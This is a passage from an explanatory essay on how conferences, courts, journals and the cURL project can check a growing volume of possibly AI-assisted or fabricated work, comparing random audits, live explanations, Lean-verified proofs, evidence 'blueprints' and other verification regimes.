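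Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the new rules. Its public list showed 1,665 papers in early November, before the videos were due, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the rules, and nobody can tell how many there would have been without them. Among the first 40 paper numbers on the list, one researcher appears on five papers, the maximum. If every paper gets three reviews, each committee member is responsible for about 50 reviews, compared with 24 if there had been 800 papers.

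A committee would therefore do better to ask for live explanations of a random sample of papers. Half-hour author interviews on 6% of the papers, with two committee members at each, would take about 100 hours, compared with 1,665 hours for all of them.

People can understand a false result and fail to understand a true one. Someone who invents a clinical trial can explain it well, because they designed it. A rule against accepting any result its authors couldn't explain would have led to the rejection of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture until people understood it. That delay may be reasonable for a conference, where people come to learn from each other, but a hospital deciding whether to use a drug needs to know whether it works and can wait for the explanation.

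### Work built to be checked

Another approach is to ask authors for work in a form that is easy to check. The clearest example is in mathematics, where an author can write a theorem and every step of its proof in the programming language Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same whether the author is a famous professor, a first-year student or an unreliable AI model.

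Requiring proofs to be checked in Lean passes all four tests unusually well. A computer does the checking, so volume is no problem. A complete and correct proof gets through, which protects honest authors, and a forger gains nothing. Better AI can find more proofs but can't make a wrong one valid. The main burden is translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, and AI makes that easier too.

But people still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of a different theorem from the one the paper describes. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting. A model could produce a thousand valid theorems in a day that no mathematician has any reason to read, and a conference with 50 places on its programme would still have to choose which papers to accept.

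People plan large Lean projects in mathematics with a tool called leanblueprint, which divides a long proof into a network of small statements and records which ones Lean has checked. Many contributors, including non-experts, can then work on separate pieces. Ma would like to use similar "blueprints" for any research that makes claims from evidence. The author would still write a paper for people to read, but would also produce a blueprint for checking, which breaks the paper into claims, pieces of evidence, assumptions and definitions and records which of them support or contradict each other.

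If a trial reports that a drug halves deaths, its blueprint would link that claim to the table of deaths in each group and to the assumption that doctors assigned patients at random. A reviewer who doubted the assumption could attach a "risk" to it, for instance that nobody had registered the trial, and the author would have to answer the risk or withdraw the claim's "supported" status. Software can also flag a claim marked as supported with no linked evidence, but it can't judge whether evidence is any good.

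Ma acknowledges that a forger can fake a blueprint as easily as a paper. But in a blueprint the forger has to make specific claims, which an auditor can test one at a time. Suppose ten of a blueprint's 40 items are false and an auditor checks four at random. The auditor has a 70% chance of picking at least one false item. If only one item is false, the chance is 10%, so a small lie in a mostly honest study would usually go undetected.

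Ma also warns that journals might demand blueprints that give authors more work without saving reviewers any time. An author can hide the hard part of an argument inside one vague item. Research based on interpretation, such as ethnography, may not fit the format. Ma has a working prototype, but no one has yet measured whether it makes checking faster. Earlier attempts to publish research as structured data stalled because authors did the work and got little in return. AI can now do much of that work, but Ma's tests would still have to show that reviewers catch more errors or finish sooner.

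cURL has a simpler version that already works. AI-written bug reports often come with a short program that triggers the bug, and a maintainer can run it to see whether the problem is real. Stenberg says that this used to be one of the hardest parts of writing a report. But the program doesn't show whether anyone would ever run into the bug in practice, which is why 41 of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner were accurate and only five mattered for security.

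### How the six regimes compare

| Regime | If submissions double | Honest people it harms | Does cheating pay? | Where better AI breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust with penalties | Almost no extra cost | Very few | Yes, if outsiders seldom find fabrications | Errors that neither the signer nor the reader notices |
| Random audits | Twice the checks, but from a low level | Very few | No, if auditors can usually prove fabrication | Fabrications that auditors can't prove |
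| Automatic checks of everything | Cheap for lookups; for judgements, people must sort twice as many comments | Those with false alarms, if nobody clears them | Yes, if a cheat can practise on the checker | Forged evidence; tools that date quickly |
| Track record and vouching | Little extra cost | Newcomers | Yes, for someone prepared to use up a good record | Records that AI makes cheap to build |
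| Live demonstration of understanding | Twice the staff time | Poor speakers and people working in a second language | Less often, if there are live questions | Coaching and synthetic presenters; sound results that no one understands yet |
| Work built to be checked | Little extra cost for proofs, unknown for other work | People whose field doesn't fit the format | No for proofs; possibly for invented data | Valid work of no importance |

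Each regime fails in different cases, so institutions can combine them. Automatic checks help most when authors run them before submitting. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors private feedback from a Google model so that they could find technical mistakes before submitting to the 2026 conference. In the earlier example, a lawyer who saw only a 1% chance that a draft contained an invented case would spend $100 worth of time looking up the cases only if the court checked at least 56% of briefs. If software reduces that cost to $1, checking about 0.6% of briefs is enough. Random audits of 6% would then deter careless people as well as deliberate cheats.

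An institution could therefore give authors a free checker, accept their work, and thoroughly audit a random 6% of it. Audited authors would have to supply records, a program that reproduces the result, or an explanation in person, depending on the work. The institution would presume that nearly everyone is honest and apply default distrust to only a few. Because those few are chosen at random, asking them for evidence would not be an accusation. Staff would also learn the rate of fabrication each year, which few institutions in this field know now, and could audit more work when fabrication increased.

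A presumption that relies on audits would fail if auditors could no longer prove fabrication, so the institution should occasionally test them by planting fabrications made with the latest models, much as Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues did. If auditors catch a smaller share than before, the institution needs to ask authors for different evidence.

None of the six regimes helps an institution choose among submissions that are all sound. STOC's committee has twice as many papers to compare, and cURL's maintainers had to decide which of 41 real problems were worth an urgent fix. Limits like STOC's five-paper cap make authors do some of the choosing. cURL raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, but a maintainer still has to read each report to decide whether it qualifies.
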